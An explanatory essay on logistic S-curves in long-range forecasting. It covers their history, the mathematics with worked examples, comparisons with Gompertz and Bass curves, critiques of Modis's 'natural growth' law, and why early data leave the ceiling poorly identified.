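# Logistic growth curves as long-range forecasting tools: when they beat curve-fitting and when deviations break them

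## What a logistic curve is and how a forecast is made from one

A logistic curve is an S-shaped graph of growth over time. It rises slowly, then fast, then levels off at a ceiling. Demographers have fitted it to census figures, epidemiologists to case counts, and marketing researchers to sales of new products. It appeals to forecasters because the formula includes the ceiling, so anyone who has the early part of the curve, and assumes growth will keep following it, can work out where growth will stop and roughly when.

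Forecasters disagree about how much to trust the logistic curve. The Italian physicist Cesare Marchetti and the physicist and business forecaster Theodore Modis hold that the curve expresses a law of growth under competition and can therefore forecast decades ahead. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) estimates that he had fitted 15,000 to 20,000 logistic curves by then, and he treats a well-established one as the result of a natural law. But Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, find that logistic curves fit past data well but predict the future poorly unless the data cover periods both before and after the point of fastest growth.

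The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst worked out the logistic curve for human populations in three papers between 1838 and 1847, and in the second he named it "logistic" without explaining why, according to Cramer (2003), *The origins and development of the logit model*. Few people took it up. In 1920 Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed of Johns Hopkins University, who did not know of Verhulst, reached the same equation while studying the population of the United States. In 1925 the mathematician Alfred Lotka extended it to manufactured products, which spread through society along the same S-shape as populations of living things, according to Modis's section of the survey *Forecasting* by Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020).

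### The equation

Take something that multiplies, such as bacteria in a dish, and let S be its size at time t. With unlimited room, every unit contributes to growth at the same rate a, so the total grows by aS per unit of time. That is exponential growth. Now suppose there is room for only M. The logistic equation multiplies the unhindered growth by the fraction of the room that is still empty:

dS/dt = aS(1 − S/M)

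While S is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As S nears M, the bracket shrinks towards zero and so does growth. This slowing is the damping. Here it is linear, so each additional unit of S lowers the percentage growth rate by the same amount. No natural law requires the damping to be linear. *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation* (Shulman, 1997) translates a passage in which Verhulst wrote that one could make infinitely many hypotheses about the slowing and that he had picked the simplest.

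The equation is easiest to solve by way of the ratio of filled room to empty room, S/(M − S). Differentiating this ratio gives M(dS/dt)/(M − S)², and putting the logistic equation in place of dS/dt reduces that to a times the ratio itself. So the ratio grows exponentially at the constant rate a, and it never slows down, however close S comes to M. If t0 is the moment when filled and empty room are equal, then

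S/(M − S) = exp(a(t − t0))

and solving for S gives the logistic curve:

S(t) = M / (1 + exp(−a(t − t0)))

Three numbers determine the curve: the ceiling M, the growth rate a, and the midpoint t0, the time when S reaches half the ceiling. Growth is fastest at the midpoint, because S(1 − S/M) is largest when S = M/2, and the curve climbs there at a rate of aM/4 per unit of time. The second half of the curve is the first half rotated 180 degrees about the midpoint.

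Taking logarithms of the ratio gives ln(S/(M − S)) = a(t − t0), which is a straight line with slope a that crosses zero at the midpoint. *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) applies this transformation to the shares of different technologies in electricity supply. People judge straight lines far better than bends, and before computers a forecaster could extend the line with a ruler. But plotting the ratio requires a value for M, which is usually what the forecaster wants to find out.

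The ratio also gives the time growth takes. It is 1/9 at 10% of the ceiling and 9 at 90%, so in between it has to grow 81-fold, which takes ln(81)/a, or about 4.4/a. The middle half of the rise, from 25% to 75%, takes half as long. The choice of 10% and 90% is a convention. Levinson shows in *The ‘b’s’ Knees* (2026) that several rival rules for dating "take-off" and "maturity" amount to choosing other percentages. Extending the tangent at the midpoint to the floor and the ceiling gives about 12% and 88%, and a rule based on the third derivative gives about 21% and 79%. Two studies can therefore date the maturity of the same technology years apart even when they agree on the curve.

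### A worked series

Suppose the ceiling is 1,000, and the ratio starts at 1/32 and doubles at every step. S equals 1,000 times the ratio, divided by one plus the ratio, so its values from step 0 to step 8 are 30.3, 58.8, 111.1, 200, 333, 500, 667, 800 and 889. The growth rate is ln 2, or 0.693 per step. S reaches its midpoint at step 5 and takes 6.3 steps to rise from 100 to 900.

Percentage growth on a logistic curve falls from the start, not only as the curve nears its limit. In this series, the percentage increases are 94, 89, 80, 67, 50, 33, 20 and 11. The British statistician Udny Yule drew a practical test from this property in his 1925 presidential address to the Royal Statistical Society, which Shulman reprints in part. If a population's percentage growth is steadily rising, apart from temporary disturbances, the population is not following a single logistic curve.

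Suppose a forecaster at step 2 has only the first three values. Their reciprocals, 1 divided by each value, are 0.033, 0.017 and 0.009. Along a logistic curve, the gaps between successive reciprocals shrink by a constant factor. Here they halve, from 0.016 to 0.008, so the next gaps must be 0.004, 0.002 and 0.001. The next reciprocals are then 0.005, 0.003 and 0.002, and the next values are 200, 333 and 500. All the remaining gaps add up to 0.008, so the reciprocal falls from 0.009 towards 0.001, and the ceiling is 1,000.

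These three numbers determine the whole future curve, even though the coverage, meaning the share of the ceiling already reached by the last data point, is only 11%. Sandberg and colleagues confirm that three values without any error are enough to fix a logistic curve. Verhulst, and later Pearl and Reed, put their curves through three observed points each. But real data contain errors, so a forecaster normally uses every point and has a computer find the M, a and t0 that minimize the sum of the squared distances between curve and data. Modis also gives less weight to points he considers more uncertain.

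Another way to look for the ceiling is to try several values and see which one makes the plot straightest. For the first four values of the series, the ratio doubles at each step when the ceiling is correct. With a trial ceiling of 500, it grows by factors of 2.07, 2.14 and 2.33, so the line bends upwards. With 2,000, the factors are 1.97, 1.94 and 1.89, so the line bends slightly down. Errors of a few per cent in the data would hide this second bend, even though 2,000 is twice the correct ceiling.

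### Curve-fitting

Curve-fitting means extending a formula of any kind because it matches past data, with no claim about what causes the growth. Two common formulas, applied to the first three values of the same series, perform quite differently.

An exponential through the first and third values gives 58.0 at step 1, where the true value is 58.8, so it fits the available data very well. But by step 8 it reaches about 5,480, six times the true value. A quadratic, the simplest curve with one bend, can pass through all three values exactly, and it gives 924 at step 8, only 4% too high.

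| Step | Logistic (true value) | Exponential | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.3 | 30.3 | 30.3 |
| 1 | 58.8 | 58.0 | 58.8 |
| 2 | 111.1 | 111.1 | 111.1 |
| 3 | 200 | 213 | 187 |
| 4 | 333 | 407 | 287 |
| 5 | 500 | 780 | 411 |
| 6 | 667 | 1,494 | 558 |
| 7 | 800 | 2,860 | 729 |
| 8 | 889 | 5,480 | 924 |
| 12 | 992 | 73,600 | 1,941 |

The quadratic is accurate at step 8 only by luck. It is too low from step 3 to step 7, crosses the true curve shortly before step 8, and then climbs to 1,941 at step 12, where the true value is 992. Someone who checked the forecast only at step 8 would conclude that the quadratic is a good long-range method. One accurate value is weak evidence that a forecasting formula works, and this is also true of a logistic.

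The logistic was bound to win this comparison because the data came from a logistic curve. If the data had come from a process that really does grow exponentially, a forecaster who insisted on a ceiling would have failed. The example shows that if a process is logistic, using that knowledge greatly improves the forecast, but it doesn't help us decide whether a real process is logistic. A forecaster who picks a logistic only because it fits the data closely is curve-fitting as much as one who picks a quadratic.

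Pearl and Reed opened their 1920 paper, as Shulman reproduces it, by granting that ordinary curve-fitting can describe a population's past very accurately and is useful for estimating numbers between two censuses. But they warned that a good description need not give "any inkling whatever as to the underlying organic laws". They therefore first reasoned out what a law of population would have to look like in a limited area, and then compared the result with the census.

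### Yearly amounts or running totals

Before fitting a curve, the forecaster has to decide what S measures. Product sales, for example, can be counted as an amount per year or as a running total since launch, and the two choices lead to very different forecasts. If the running total follows a logistic curve, the yearly amount follows that curve's slope, which is bell-shaped. It rises, peaks at the midpoint and falls back toward zero. In the worked series, the additions per step are 28.5, 52.3, 88.9, 133, 167, 167, 133 and 88.9. A forecaster at step 6 who had seen only the first six might well take them for an S-curve about to level off near 170, and would not expect the next two to fall.

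For the sales of a new product, Modis thinks the running total is the obvious choice, because the market will eventually fill up. For the Internet or the population of the Earth, he thinks it is obviously wrong, because both are here to stay and the current number is what matters. For cases in between, he says there is no universal answer, so the forecaster must judge what is growing and what niche it fills, meaning the limited resource, market or space that the growth uses up. Sandberg and colleagues say that running totals nearly always make the calculations more stable. Even if they do, the forecaster still has to judge whether the thing being forecast will end.

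Modis fitted two S-curves to Microsoft's revenue and got forecasts he called "dramatically different." The first curve, fitted to quarterly revenue corrected for inflation, predicts that revenue will climb to a plateau and stay there. The second, fitted to cumulative revenue since the company's founding, puts a ceiling on the total Microsoft will ever earn, so quarterly revenue must peak and then fall to nothing. Modis preferred the second forecast because he thought Microsoft's niche could well be half full already.

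If the curve was half full in 2007, revenue should have peaked at about that time. Since the curve is symmetric, revenue in 2025 should then have been back at its level of about 1989. Instead, a single division of the company took in $120.8 billion in fiscal 2025, about 13% more than the year before, according to an analysis by the Henry Fund (2026), an investment fund at the University of Iowa. The preferred forecast failed badly. Modis had attached the condition that Microsoft not change so much that it became a different "species", and a defender could say that its move into cloud computing was such a change. That defense looks weak, since the division is the one that sells Microsoft 365, the successor to the office programs of 2007. The wider problem is that the decisive choice, between plateau and decline, was based on a judgment about what Microsoft is rather than on the curve.

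### Market shares

A third option is to fit neither the yearly amount nor the total but a share of the market. This is the idea of Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*. Their model describes a new product replacing an old one that does the same job. If f is the new product's share, then

df/dt = af(1 − f)

which is the logistic equation with a ceiling of 1, or 100%. The ratio f/(1 − f) is now simply the new product's sales divided by the old one's, and on a logarithmic scale it should fall on a straight line. Synthetic rubber replacing natural rubber and plastic replacing leather are among the cases to which researchers have applied the model, as *Emergence of Scaling in Complex Substitutive Systems* (2017) notes.

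With shares, the forecaster has to estimate two numbers instead of three, because the ceiling is already known. Shares can also follow a regular pattern when the raw quantities don't. While cars were displacing horses in the United States, the total number of vehicles was growing exponentially, so neither the number of horses nor the number of cars looks much like a logistic curve. Their shares of the total, however, follow logistic curves closely, with horses falling and cars rising, and the curves cross in about 1915, according to *An age structured demographic theory of technological change* (2013).

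Yet a product's share can approach its ceiling of 100% without any resource running out, unlike a population in a limited territory. Suppose sales of the old product grow by 2% a year and sales of the new one by 12%, both without limit. The ratio of new to old then grows at a constant rate, so the new product's share follows a perfect logistic curve. *Evolutionary Model of a Anonymous Consumer Durable Market* (2013) derives the Fisher-Pry equation in much this way, from one product's constant advantage in "fitness" over its rivals. A straight line on the plot is therefore evidence of a constant advantage rather than a finite niche, and the forecast will hold as long as the advantage stays constant. Fisher and Pry seem to have held a similar view. In a passage that *Killer Technologies* (2019) quotes, they took the speed of a substitution to measure the imbalance between the two competitors,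 and not simply the pace of technical progress.

Forecasting market shares also has drawbacks. A forecast that a product will take 80% of a market must be combined with a forecast of the market's size to give a quantity. The assumption that the newcomer will take the whole market can be wrong. A third competitor with a small share is easy to overlook. The historian of technology Frank Geels objected that the story of cars replacing horses left out electric trams and bicycles. Marchetti and his colleagues later extended the method to several competitors in the logistic substitution model, which they used to forecast the world's sources of energy.

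### The Bass and Gompertz curves

The logistic is one S-curve among many, and two others turn up constantly beside it. The marketing scholar Frank Bass published the first in 1969, for sales of new consumer goods. Where F is the fraction of eventual buyers who have already bought, Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, give his equation as

dF/dt = (1 − F)(p + qF)

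Here q measures imitation, the influence of people who already own the product, and p measures purchases that happen without it. With p at zero, this is the logistic equation. The difference matters most at launch, because a Bass curve can start from zero owners but a logistic curve can't, since there would be nobody to imitate. The Bass curve also grows fastest a little before the halfway point, when the fraction of eventual buyers who have bought is 1/2 − p/2q. If p were 0.03 a year and q were 0.4, sales would peak after about six years, when 46% of the eventual buyers had bought.

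The Gompertz curve, which comes from nineteenth-century work on human mortality, departs further from the logistic. Its formula is S = M exp(−exp(−b(t − t0))). Growth is fastest at 37% of the ceiling instead of 50%, then slows gradually, so the curve is lopsided, with a long upper part. Yule acknowledged that the logistic's symmetry was a limitation and thought only experience could show how often it would hold. Assuming symmetry can change a forecast considerably. If growth has just passed its fastest point and S is 500, the logistic curve puts the ceiling at 1,000 and the Gompertz curve puts it at 1,359.

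## The theoretical argument that natural growth forecasts better than curve-fitting

The choice between a logistic and a Gompertz curve can affect a forecast more than anything in the data. In the worked series, a Gompertz curve can pass exactly through the first three values, as the true logistic does. At step 3 the Gompertz gives 204 and the logistic gives 200, but the Gompertz has a ceiling of about 300 million instead of 1,000. A forecaster can hardly tell from the early data which curve is right, but Modis believes it is possible to tell from theory.

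Modis (2024) claims in *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* that the logistic can forecast further ahead and more accurately than simple curve-fitting because it describes a natural law. The argument is that something that multiplies, and whose members compete for a limited resource, grows along a logistic curve and, under natural conditions, keeps growing until it fills its niche. The visible part of the curve therefore contains information about the part still to come. Wars, decrees and other disturbances can push the data off the curve, but they meet resistance, and most of the deviations disappear.

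Modis applies this widely. *Quis pendit ipsa pretia* (2011), a study of Facebook's growth and value, quotes him extending it to product sales, the spread of ideas, an athlete's performance and an artist's lifetime output. In his section of the survey by Petropoulos and colleagues, he adds diseases that compete for victims and possible accidents that compete to happen.

Modis also sets three conditions. First, the thing that grows should be a well-defined "species" that stays much the same throughout. In his 2007 essay, he argues that the Soviet Union met this condition better than the United States, because it began at a definite moment and its mix of cultures changed little, while the United States took 150 years to take shape and never stopped receiving immigrants. Second, the forecaster should count physical quantities and avoid prices. Modis points out that Van Gogh died poor and his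 paintings now sell for fortunes, although the art has not changed. His own 2007 curves for Microsoft's revenue break this rule. Third, circumstances should remain "natural", a word he uses in a special sense.

### Multiplication and competition

The theory works best for bacteria in a bottle of broth, an example Marchetti (1991) gives in *The Future*. We can measure the food by the number of bacteria it can still become. If the broth can make 1,000 bacteria and 200 already exist, there is food left for 800. If bacteria turn food into more bacteria at a rate proportional to both their number and the remaining food, their growth follows the logistic equation exactly. Every term in the equation has a physical meaning, and an experimenter can measure the niche, the total number of bacteria the broth can make, before any growth takes place.

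But the result depends on the assumption about feeding. If the bacteria ate at full speed until the broth was nearly empty, they would grow exponentially almost to the end and then stop abruptly. They would still be multiplying and competing for a limited resource. A more general equation covers a range of such cases:

dS/dt = aS(1 − (S/M)^θ)

With θ equal to 1, this is the logistic. With θ equal to 2, the damping comes later and growth is fastest at 58% of the ceiling instead of 50%. If growth peaked at a size of 500, the ceiling would then be 866, not the 1,000 that the logistic implies. Multiplication in a limited niche implies that growth will level off, but it doesn't imply a logistic curve. *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (2012), a review of models of how ideas spread, also warns that not every scheme of interaction leads to logistic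 growth.

Outside biology, it is often unclear what is multiplying. Marchetti fits logistic curves to the number of aircraft that Lufthansa owns, the founding of Gothic cathedrals and the publications of Alfred Lotka. Aircraft don't reproduce, but the profits from each plane may help pay for the next. That would make growth roughly proportional to the size of the fleet, though this would have to be shown. For Lotka's publications, Marchetti offers only a comparison with rabbits multiplying until they fill their niche. After about a thousand cases, he writes that he cannot yet explain why everything works this way. His law is therefore a regularity that he has observed many times, and where nobody can say what makes the thing multiply, the theory adds little to the fit.

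The word "competition" also needs care, because the logistic equation describes competition among members of the same species. Modis (1997) himself writes, in an article on corporations as competing species, that the S-curve law does not generally apply when more than one species is present, since one may interfere with the growth of another. If a rival of size R uses the same room, the simplest correction is

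dS/dt = aS(1 − (S + R)/M)

If a niche has room for 1,000 and a rival permanently holds 300 places, growth stops at 700. Most products have rivals. In his 1992 book *Prediction*, extracts of which appear in *S-curves (Theodore Modis)* (2021), Modis says that when products are too similar to have their own niches, the forecaster must consider their combined population. That is reasonable, but the resulting forecast covers the whole category and doesn't tell a firm what its own sales will be.

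### Whether niches fill

In his 2007 essay, Modis says that logistic curves can forecast because no niche in nature was ever left partially completed under natural circumstances. He cites no evidence for this sweeping claim, and Marchetti, his closest ally, reports something different.

Marchetti finds that companies grow as if towards a definite limit but usually don't reach it, and gives Fiat as an example. The critical age seems to come at 80% or 85% of a company's potential, presumably because of competition from several sides. If growth stops there, even a perfect estimate of the company's curve would put its final size 18% to 25% too high. Marchetti also says that a new species in the economy usually arrives before the old one has fully occupied its niche.

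A deeper difficulty is that the niche can seldom be measured directly. For mainframe computers in Japan, Marchetti calculated its size "by best fit" and got about 140,000 machines. Nobody had counted the places where a mainframe could go. If the number had stopped at 120,000, one could have said that the niche was 120,000 and had filled. The claim that niches fill can be tested only if someone can measure the niche separately, as with the broth. Market shares partly avoid this problem because the whole is always 100%, although a newcomer need not win all of it. Marchetti acknowledges that even biologists have no "bulletproof definition" of a niche.

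Niches can also change size while something is growing into them. Marchetti notes that the simple logistic assumes no competitors, a niche of constant size, and a species and surroundings that stay the same. He thought that human populations generally don't meet these conditions because new technologies keep changing the niche. Pearl and Reed had already allowed for a succession of ceilings. As *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* (2025) describes their account, a population can move on to a new logistic curve well before it approaches the ceiling of the old one, so no plateau ever appears. This keeps the logistic usable for describing past growth, but it helps much less with forecasting, which would require knowing in advance when the next curve begins.

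### Natural conditions

When Modis showed logistic forecasts to marketers, they tended to ask whether this was what would happen if they did nothing. He replied that it was what would happen if they kept doing the same types of things as before. When they asked about a powerful new product from a competitor, he asked how often competitors had launched one during the years the data covered, and the answer was always "many times". Such launches were therefore part of the natural conditions, which include every type of event that occurred in those years. An event of a type that did not occur in those years, such as a nuclear war, is a valid reason to doubt the forecast.

 

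A logistic forecast resembles any other extrapolation in this respect. Someone who extends a straight line can also say that its slope already includes the effects of past wars, laws and product launches. The condition helps explain why a trend of any shape might continue, but it gives no reason to prefer the logistic shape.

It is also hard to apply. In the energy paper, Modis fits total world consumption to data from 1860 onwards, which include both world wars. Yet he names major wars among the "unseen-yet events" that would interrupt his forecasts. He fits each energy source's share to data from 1965 onwards, which include no world war. He forecasts each source by multiplying the total by its share, so a third world war would count as natural for the total but unnatural for the share. He may mean only wars bigger than any so far, but then the size of an event matters as well as its type,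 and he gives no scale for size.

New technologies raise the same problem. Modis expects most of his energy forecasts to hold despite breakthroughs in artificial intelligence, bioengineering or nanotechnology, because technologies of this kind emerged regularly during the window. He expects mastery of nuclear fusion to upset the forecasts. He deserves credit for naming this exception in advance, but he chose it by judgment, and another forecaster with the same curve could choose differently.

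### Deviations that close

Modis holds that deviations meet resistance, and that those caused by ill-conceived decrees are generally short-lived. Marchetti made a stronger claim about the world's energy sources. He wrote that over more than a century, deviations in their market shares never exceeded a few per cent and were "always reabsorbed elastically". This pattern did not hold in later data.

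The logistic equation doesn't produce this elasticity. Growth depends only on the present size, so the path a population followed before a shock doesn't affect what comes next. Suppose a disaster at step 5 of the worked series cuts the population from 500 to 250. The ratio of filled to empty room drops from 1 to 1/3, then doubles at every step as before. The next three values are 400, 571 and 727, instead of 667, 800 and 889. On the logarithmic plot, the data follow a new line parallel to the old one, about 1.6 steps later, and never return to the old one. The gap in numbers widens from 250 to 267, then shrinks to 15 by step 12, but only because both paths lead to the same ceiling.

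A shock that leaves the niche and the growth rate unchanged therefore makes the dates in a forecast wrong but doesn't affect the ceiling. For the data to return to the original curve, growth has to be faster for a while than the logistic equation allows. This can happen after a recession, when people who put off buying a car may all buy one soon afterward, but the forecaster needs evidence of a similar catch-up in each case. If the shock changes the size of the niche, the gap between the data and the original curve will not close, although early on it may look exactly like one that will.

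Modis also calls a deviation "natural" if the curve will later reach the same level. In the survey by Petropoulos and colleagues, he illustrates this with an upward jump in the middle of an S-curve and an equal jump near the top. In the worked series, a jump at step 5 from 500 to 667 is natural because the curve reaches 667 one step later. The same jump at step 8 takes the series to 1,056, above the ceiling, so the curve never reaches that level.

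He applies the idea to classical music. In Chopin's time, he argues, public interest was rising so steeply that listeners soon caught up with each innovation, whereas today the curve is nearly flat and a composer who innovates will never find a public. He says the vertical axis could be "importance" or "public appreciation", which makes the claim almost impossible to check. Where measurements exist, the test depends on knowing the ceiling. Fits to incomplete data tend to put the ceiling too low, so a jump that appears unnatural may only mean that the ceiling is wrong. The curve also won't catch up if the series keeps growing from its new level after the jump.

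### Fluctuations before and after growth

Real data often fluctuate at the start of growth and again near the ceiling. In *Chaoslike states can be expected before and after logistic growth* (1992), Modis and his colleague Alain Debecker derived these fluctuations from the logistic itself by letting growth proceed in separate steps instead of continuously. They did not regard the fluctuations as evidence against the logistic.

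The standard stepwise version is easy to examine. Each new value is

S + aS(1 − S/M)

When S is a small amount d below the ceiling, the next gap is about (1 − a)d. If a is below 1, the gap shrinks smoothly. If a is between 1 and 2, the population overshoots the ceiling and then settles. Above 2, it keeps swinging around the ceiling, and above about 2.57 the swings can become chaotic, meaning irregular even though the rule contains no randomness. This explains only the instability near the ceiling. Modis and Debecker use a different stepwise form that also produces early fluctuations, which they connect with a steep initial rise and with the instability at the end. They give industrial examples in which growth alternates with chaotic periods.

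It is doubtful that chaos often explains real fluctuations. In the standard version, chaos occurs only if a population more than triples at each step while it is small. Some insect populations grow that fast from one generation to the next, but world energy consumption grows far more slowly from year to year. *Chaos in ecology is more common than you think* notes that simple models of this type describe real population fluctuations rather poorly, even though chaos can occur in ecosystems with many species. A simpler explanation for early swings is that a few large orders can move a small total. Marchetti found that technologies with less than 1% of a market behave erratically and that their growth rates usually stabilize above 5%.

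Expecting fluctuations at both ends of the curve makes the logistic harder to test, because the ends are where an S-curve differs most from a straight line. Modis concedes that a straight line fits an S-curve if one ignores the beginning and end, and he thinks there is some justification for ignoring them.

### What a good fit can show

Modis made that concession in reply to Marchetti. He had once suggested to Marchetti that anything that grows will fit a logistic, and Marchetti agreed: "Anything that begins and ends an existence will fit a logistic." Modis took this as a playful provocation and answered that establishing a natural law takes more than that. The forecaster should have good reasons to expect a species that multiplies and competes for a limited resource.

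Yet he also allows one to conclude that growth is logistic if the data fit a large section of an S-curve well. Identifying the species and its resource then adds confidence but is not essential.

Pearl and Reed warned in 1920 that curve-fitting cannot "in and of itself demonstrate the fundamental law" behind the change in population. Any other curve that fit the census equally well would have the same support.

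Other curves often fit the data equally well. Winsor, in *The Gompertz curve as a growth curve*, saw no particular reason to expect the Gompertz to fit a wider range of data than any other S-curve with three constants, such as the logistic. The mathematician William Feller used this point to attack the supposed law of logistic growth, arguing in *On the logistic law of growth and its empirical verifications in biology* (1940) that rival curves could fit the biological data that others had offered as proof of it. In a later textbook on probability, he named the cumulative normal curve, the running total of the bell curve, as one such rival.

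Feller also points out in his textbook that researchers had fitted logistic curves to both the height and the weight of plants and animals, although height and weight cannot both follow a logistic law. If an animal keeps its proportions as it grows, its weight varies with the cube of its height. If its height follows a logistic curve, its weight grows fastest at 42% of its final value, whereas a logistic curve grows fastest at 50%. At least one of the two fits must therefore be wrong as a statement of law, however closely it matches the data.

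Wolfram's *Comparison of Six Sigmoid Growth Curve Models* lets users generate data from any of six S-curves and fit the data with any other. Most of the curves are interchangeable by the usual statistical measures of fit.

A forecaster who wants to infer logistic growth from a fit should show that the logistic fits better than a Gompertz or a normal curve, not just that it fits well. More complete data make this comparison easier, because symmetric and asymmetric curves diverge in the upper half. But by then most of the growth is over, so there is much less left to forecast.

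### Mutations and refutation

In the 1992 extracts in *S-curves (Theodore Modis)*, Modis says that economists and meteorologists would modify their model when evidence contradicts it. With natural growth in competition, however, he argues that "the theory is fundamental" and that any deviation must come from how the forecaster used the model. By 2007, Modis was more troubled. He wrote that a law that becomes violated "is not much of a law", after seeing excellent fits produce forecasts that later data invalidated.

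He then explains how this can happen without any fault in the law. The forecaster may have chosen the wrong species, or fitted a running total instead of the yearly amount. An unprecedented event may have intervened. The species may have undergone a "mutation", a change so great that it has become something else and needs its own curve. Any of these explanations can be true, but if all of them are available after every failure, no result could count against the law, and its survival is not evidence for it.

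Modis's reply about the Nobel Prize is better because it includes a standard he could have failed. Ten years after he forecast the number of American laureates, the forecast proved 18% too low, and two critics, Golden and Zantek, publicized the error. Modis answered that he had been unlucky, because 18% was within the error expected at 95% confidence, assuming an uncertainty of 10% in each data point. The 10% is the weak part of his reply, since Modis himself says that the uncertainty of such data can generally be estimated only roughly, and a higher estimate would excuse a larger miss.

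Protecting a law from contrary evidence can be reasonable. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's law of gravity and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated where the planet should be, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They tried the same thing when Mercury strayed, but found no planet, and only a new theory of gravity explained the orbit. Supposing an unseen planet was reasonable in both cases because it led to a further prediction that could fail.

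Explaining a deviation as a mutation can meet this standard. Modis treats shale oil as a mutation of the American oil industry, which implies that output from conventional wells should continue along its old curve, and anyone can check whether it does. The explanation fails the standard if the only reason to identify a mutation is that the forecast failed. Even when the mutation is genuine, people who relied on the forecast were still misled, so the law of growth may hold without being a reliable way to forecast decades ahead.

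Modis does give up particular models. He calls Marchetti's picture of world energy "unquestionably no longer valid", regroups the energy sources and fits new logistic curves to them. He also says in the 2007 essay that the ultimate test of a forecaster is how good the forecasts are, and by that standard the theory has to be judged by its results.

### The statistical argument

Logistic curves could forecast well even if no law of natural growth existed, because they have few adjustable numbers. Formulas with many adjustable numbers tend to overfit, following accidental errors in the data as if these were part of the trend. Petropoulos and colleagues observe in the introduction to their survey that simple methods are quite robust and less prone to overfitting than complex ones.

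Extrapolation magnifies errors in the data. In a forecast for step 8 of the worked series, a straight line through the values at steps 1 and 2 multiplies an error in the later value by 7. With a quadratic through the first three values, an error of one unit at step 1 moves the forecast by 48 units. With a cubic through the first four, an error of one unit at step 2 moves it by 140 units. Each additional bend makes the forecast more sensitive to noise, even though the curve fits the past better.

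The logistic has only three parameters, and it levels off at a ceiling. The ceiling is probably more important, because a quadratic also has three parameters and still reached nearly twice the true value by step 12. A ceiling keeps a long-range forecast from growing without limit, but if the quantity being forecast keeps growing, the forecast will be too low, and further off every year. A ceiling also helps little if its height is badly wrong.

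The statistical argument doesn't favour the logistic over other simple curves that level off, so it leads to different expectations from the causal one. If Modis is right about the law, the logistic should forecast better than a Gompertz curve with the same number of parameters, especially for things that clearly multiply within a measured niche. If the logistic succeeds because it is simple and has a ceiling, the two curves should do about equally well on average, and the logistic should be as useful for an airline's fleet as for bacteria in broth.

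## Mathematical limits on what early data can reveal

A logistic curve can be hard to forecast with, despite having only three parameters, because the data reveal them at different stages of growth. Data from far below the ceiling contain plenty of information about the growth rate but very little about the damping, which sets the ceiling by bringing growth to zero. This is the central result of *Sigmoids behaving badly*, in which Sandberg and colleagues give two reasons why it makes early forecasts unreliable. Small errors in early data leave the ceiling very uncertain, even if the process is logistic. And if the process might follow some other S-curve, even error-free early data can be compatible with many different ceilings.

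Both problems concern identifiability, meaning whether the data can determine a model's parameters. A parameter is identifiable in principle if unlimited, error-free observations would determine it, and identifiable in practice if the data a forecaster can actually get will determine it. *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting* (2025) points out that a parameter can be identifiable in principle but not in practice. *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (2026) reports that parameters of growth models can remain uncertain even when the fitted curve closely matches the observations.

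In principle, three exact values are enough to determine a logistic curve's ceiling, but the worked series shows that small errors in the data can make the ceiling unidentifiable in practice.

### Three points and a small error

The series begins 30.3, 58.8, 111.1, and the reciprocals of these values are u1 = 0.033, u2 = 0.017 and u3 = 0.009. Since the distance between the reciprocal and 1/M shrinks by the same factor at every step,

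(u2 − 1/M)² = (u1 − 1/M)(u3 − 1/M)

and multiplying this out gives

1/M = (u1u3 − u2²)/(u1 + u3 − 2u2)

With the exact values, the numerator is 0.000297 − 0.000289 = 0.000008 and the denominator is 0.008, which gives the correct ceiling of 1,000. The next table shows the results when only the third value contains a small error.

| Error in the third value | Ceiling | Growth rate per step | Midpoint |
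|---|---|---|---|
| 2% too low | 582 | 0.716 | step 4.1 |
| 1% too low | 736 | 0.705 | step 4.5 |
| None | 1,000 | 0.693 | step 5 |
| 1% too high | 1,564 | 0.682 | step 5.8 |
| 2% too high | 3,595 | 0.671 | step 7.1 |
| 3% too high | No finite ceiling | 0.661 | None |

An error of 2% changes the estimated growth rate by only about 3%, but it can lower the estimated ceiling, M, to about 580 or raise it to about 3,600. If the value is 3% too high, 1/M becomes negative, and the formula describes growth that is faster than exponential and never levels off.

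The numerator is a small difference between two nearly equal numbers. A 2% error in the third value changes the first of these numbers by about 0.000006, which is three quarters of the difference. Percentage growth shows the same sensitivity. The series grows by 94.1% in the first step and 88.9% in the second, and this slight slowing is the only sign of a ceiling in the first three values. If the third value is 2% too high, the second increase becomes 92.7%, and if it is 3% too high, the increase becomes 94.6% and the slowing disappears.

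Errors in the estimated ceiling are also larger on the high side. The formula estimates 1/M, and a 2% error in either direction moves that estimate by roughly the same amount, to 0.00172 or 0.00028. These values correspond to ceilings of about 580 and 3,600, and the second is much farther from the true ceiling. Early data can therefore rule out a low ceiling much more easily than a high one. If a forecaster knows that the first two values are exact and the third is within 2%, they can reject a ceiling of 400 but not one of 3,000.

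Forecasters can use more than three points, and if the errors are independent, four times as many points will halve the uncertainty they cause. But a recession or a war affects several years in a row, so the errors in neighbouring values often go in the same direction and don't average out. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) tested larger sets of logistic data and found that estimating the ceiling from the early and middle part of the curve produced an extremely wide confidence region, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. The ceiling was still identifiable in principle.

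### When the ceiling begins to matter

It is possible to calculate how strongly each value in a series depends on the ceiling. Keep the starting value fixed and raise the ceiling by 1%. The value at time t then rises by about

(S/M)(1 − exp(−at)) per cent

which soon becomes almost the same as the coverage. Raising the growth rate by 1% instead increases the value by about

at(1 − S/M) per cent

For the worked series, these formulas give the following effects.

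| Step | Coverage | Effect of a 1% higher growth rate | Effect of a 1% higher ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 1.23% | 0.08% |
| 5 | 50% | 1.73% | 0.48% |
| 8 | 89% | 0.62% | 0.89% |
| 12 | 99% | 0.06% | 0.99% |

At step 2, the growth rate has about fifteen times as much effect as the ceiling. Doubling the ceiling from 1,000 to 2,000 would raise the third value only from 111 to 116, and removing the ceiling would raise it to 121. So with the same start and growth rate, changing the ceiling to anything above 1,000 raises the third value by at most 9%.

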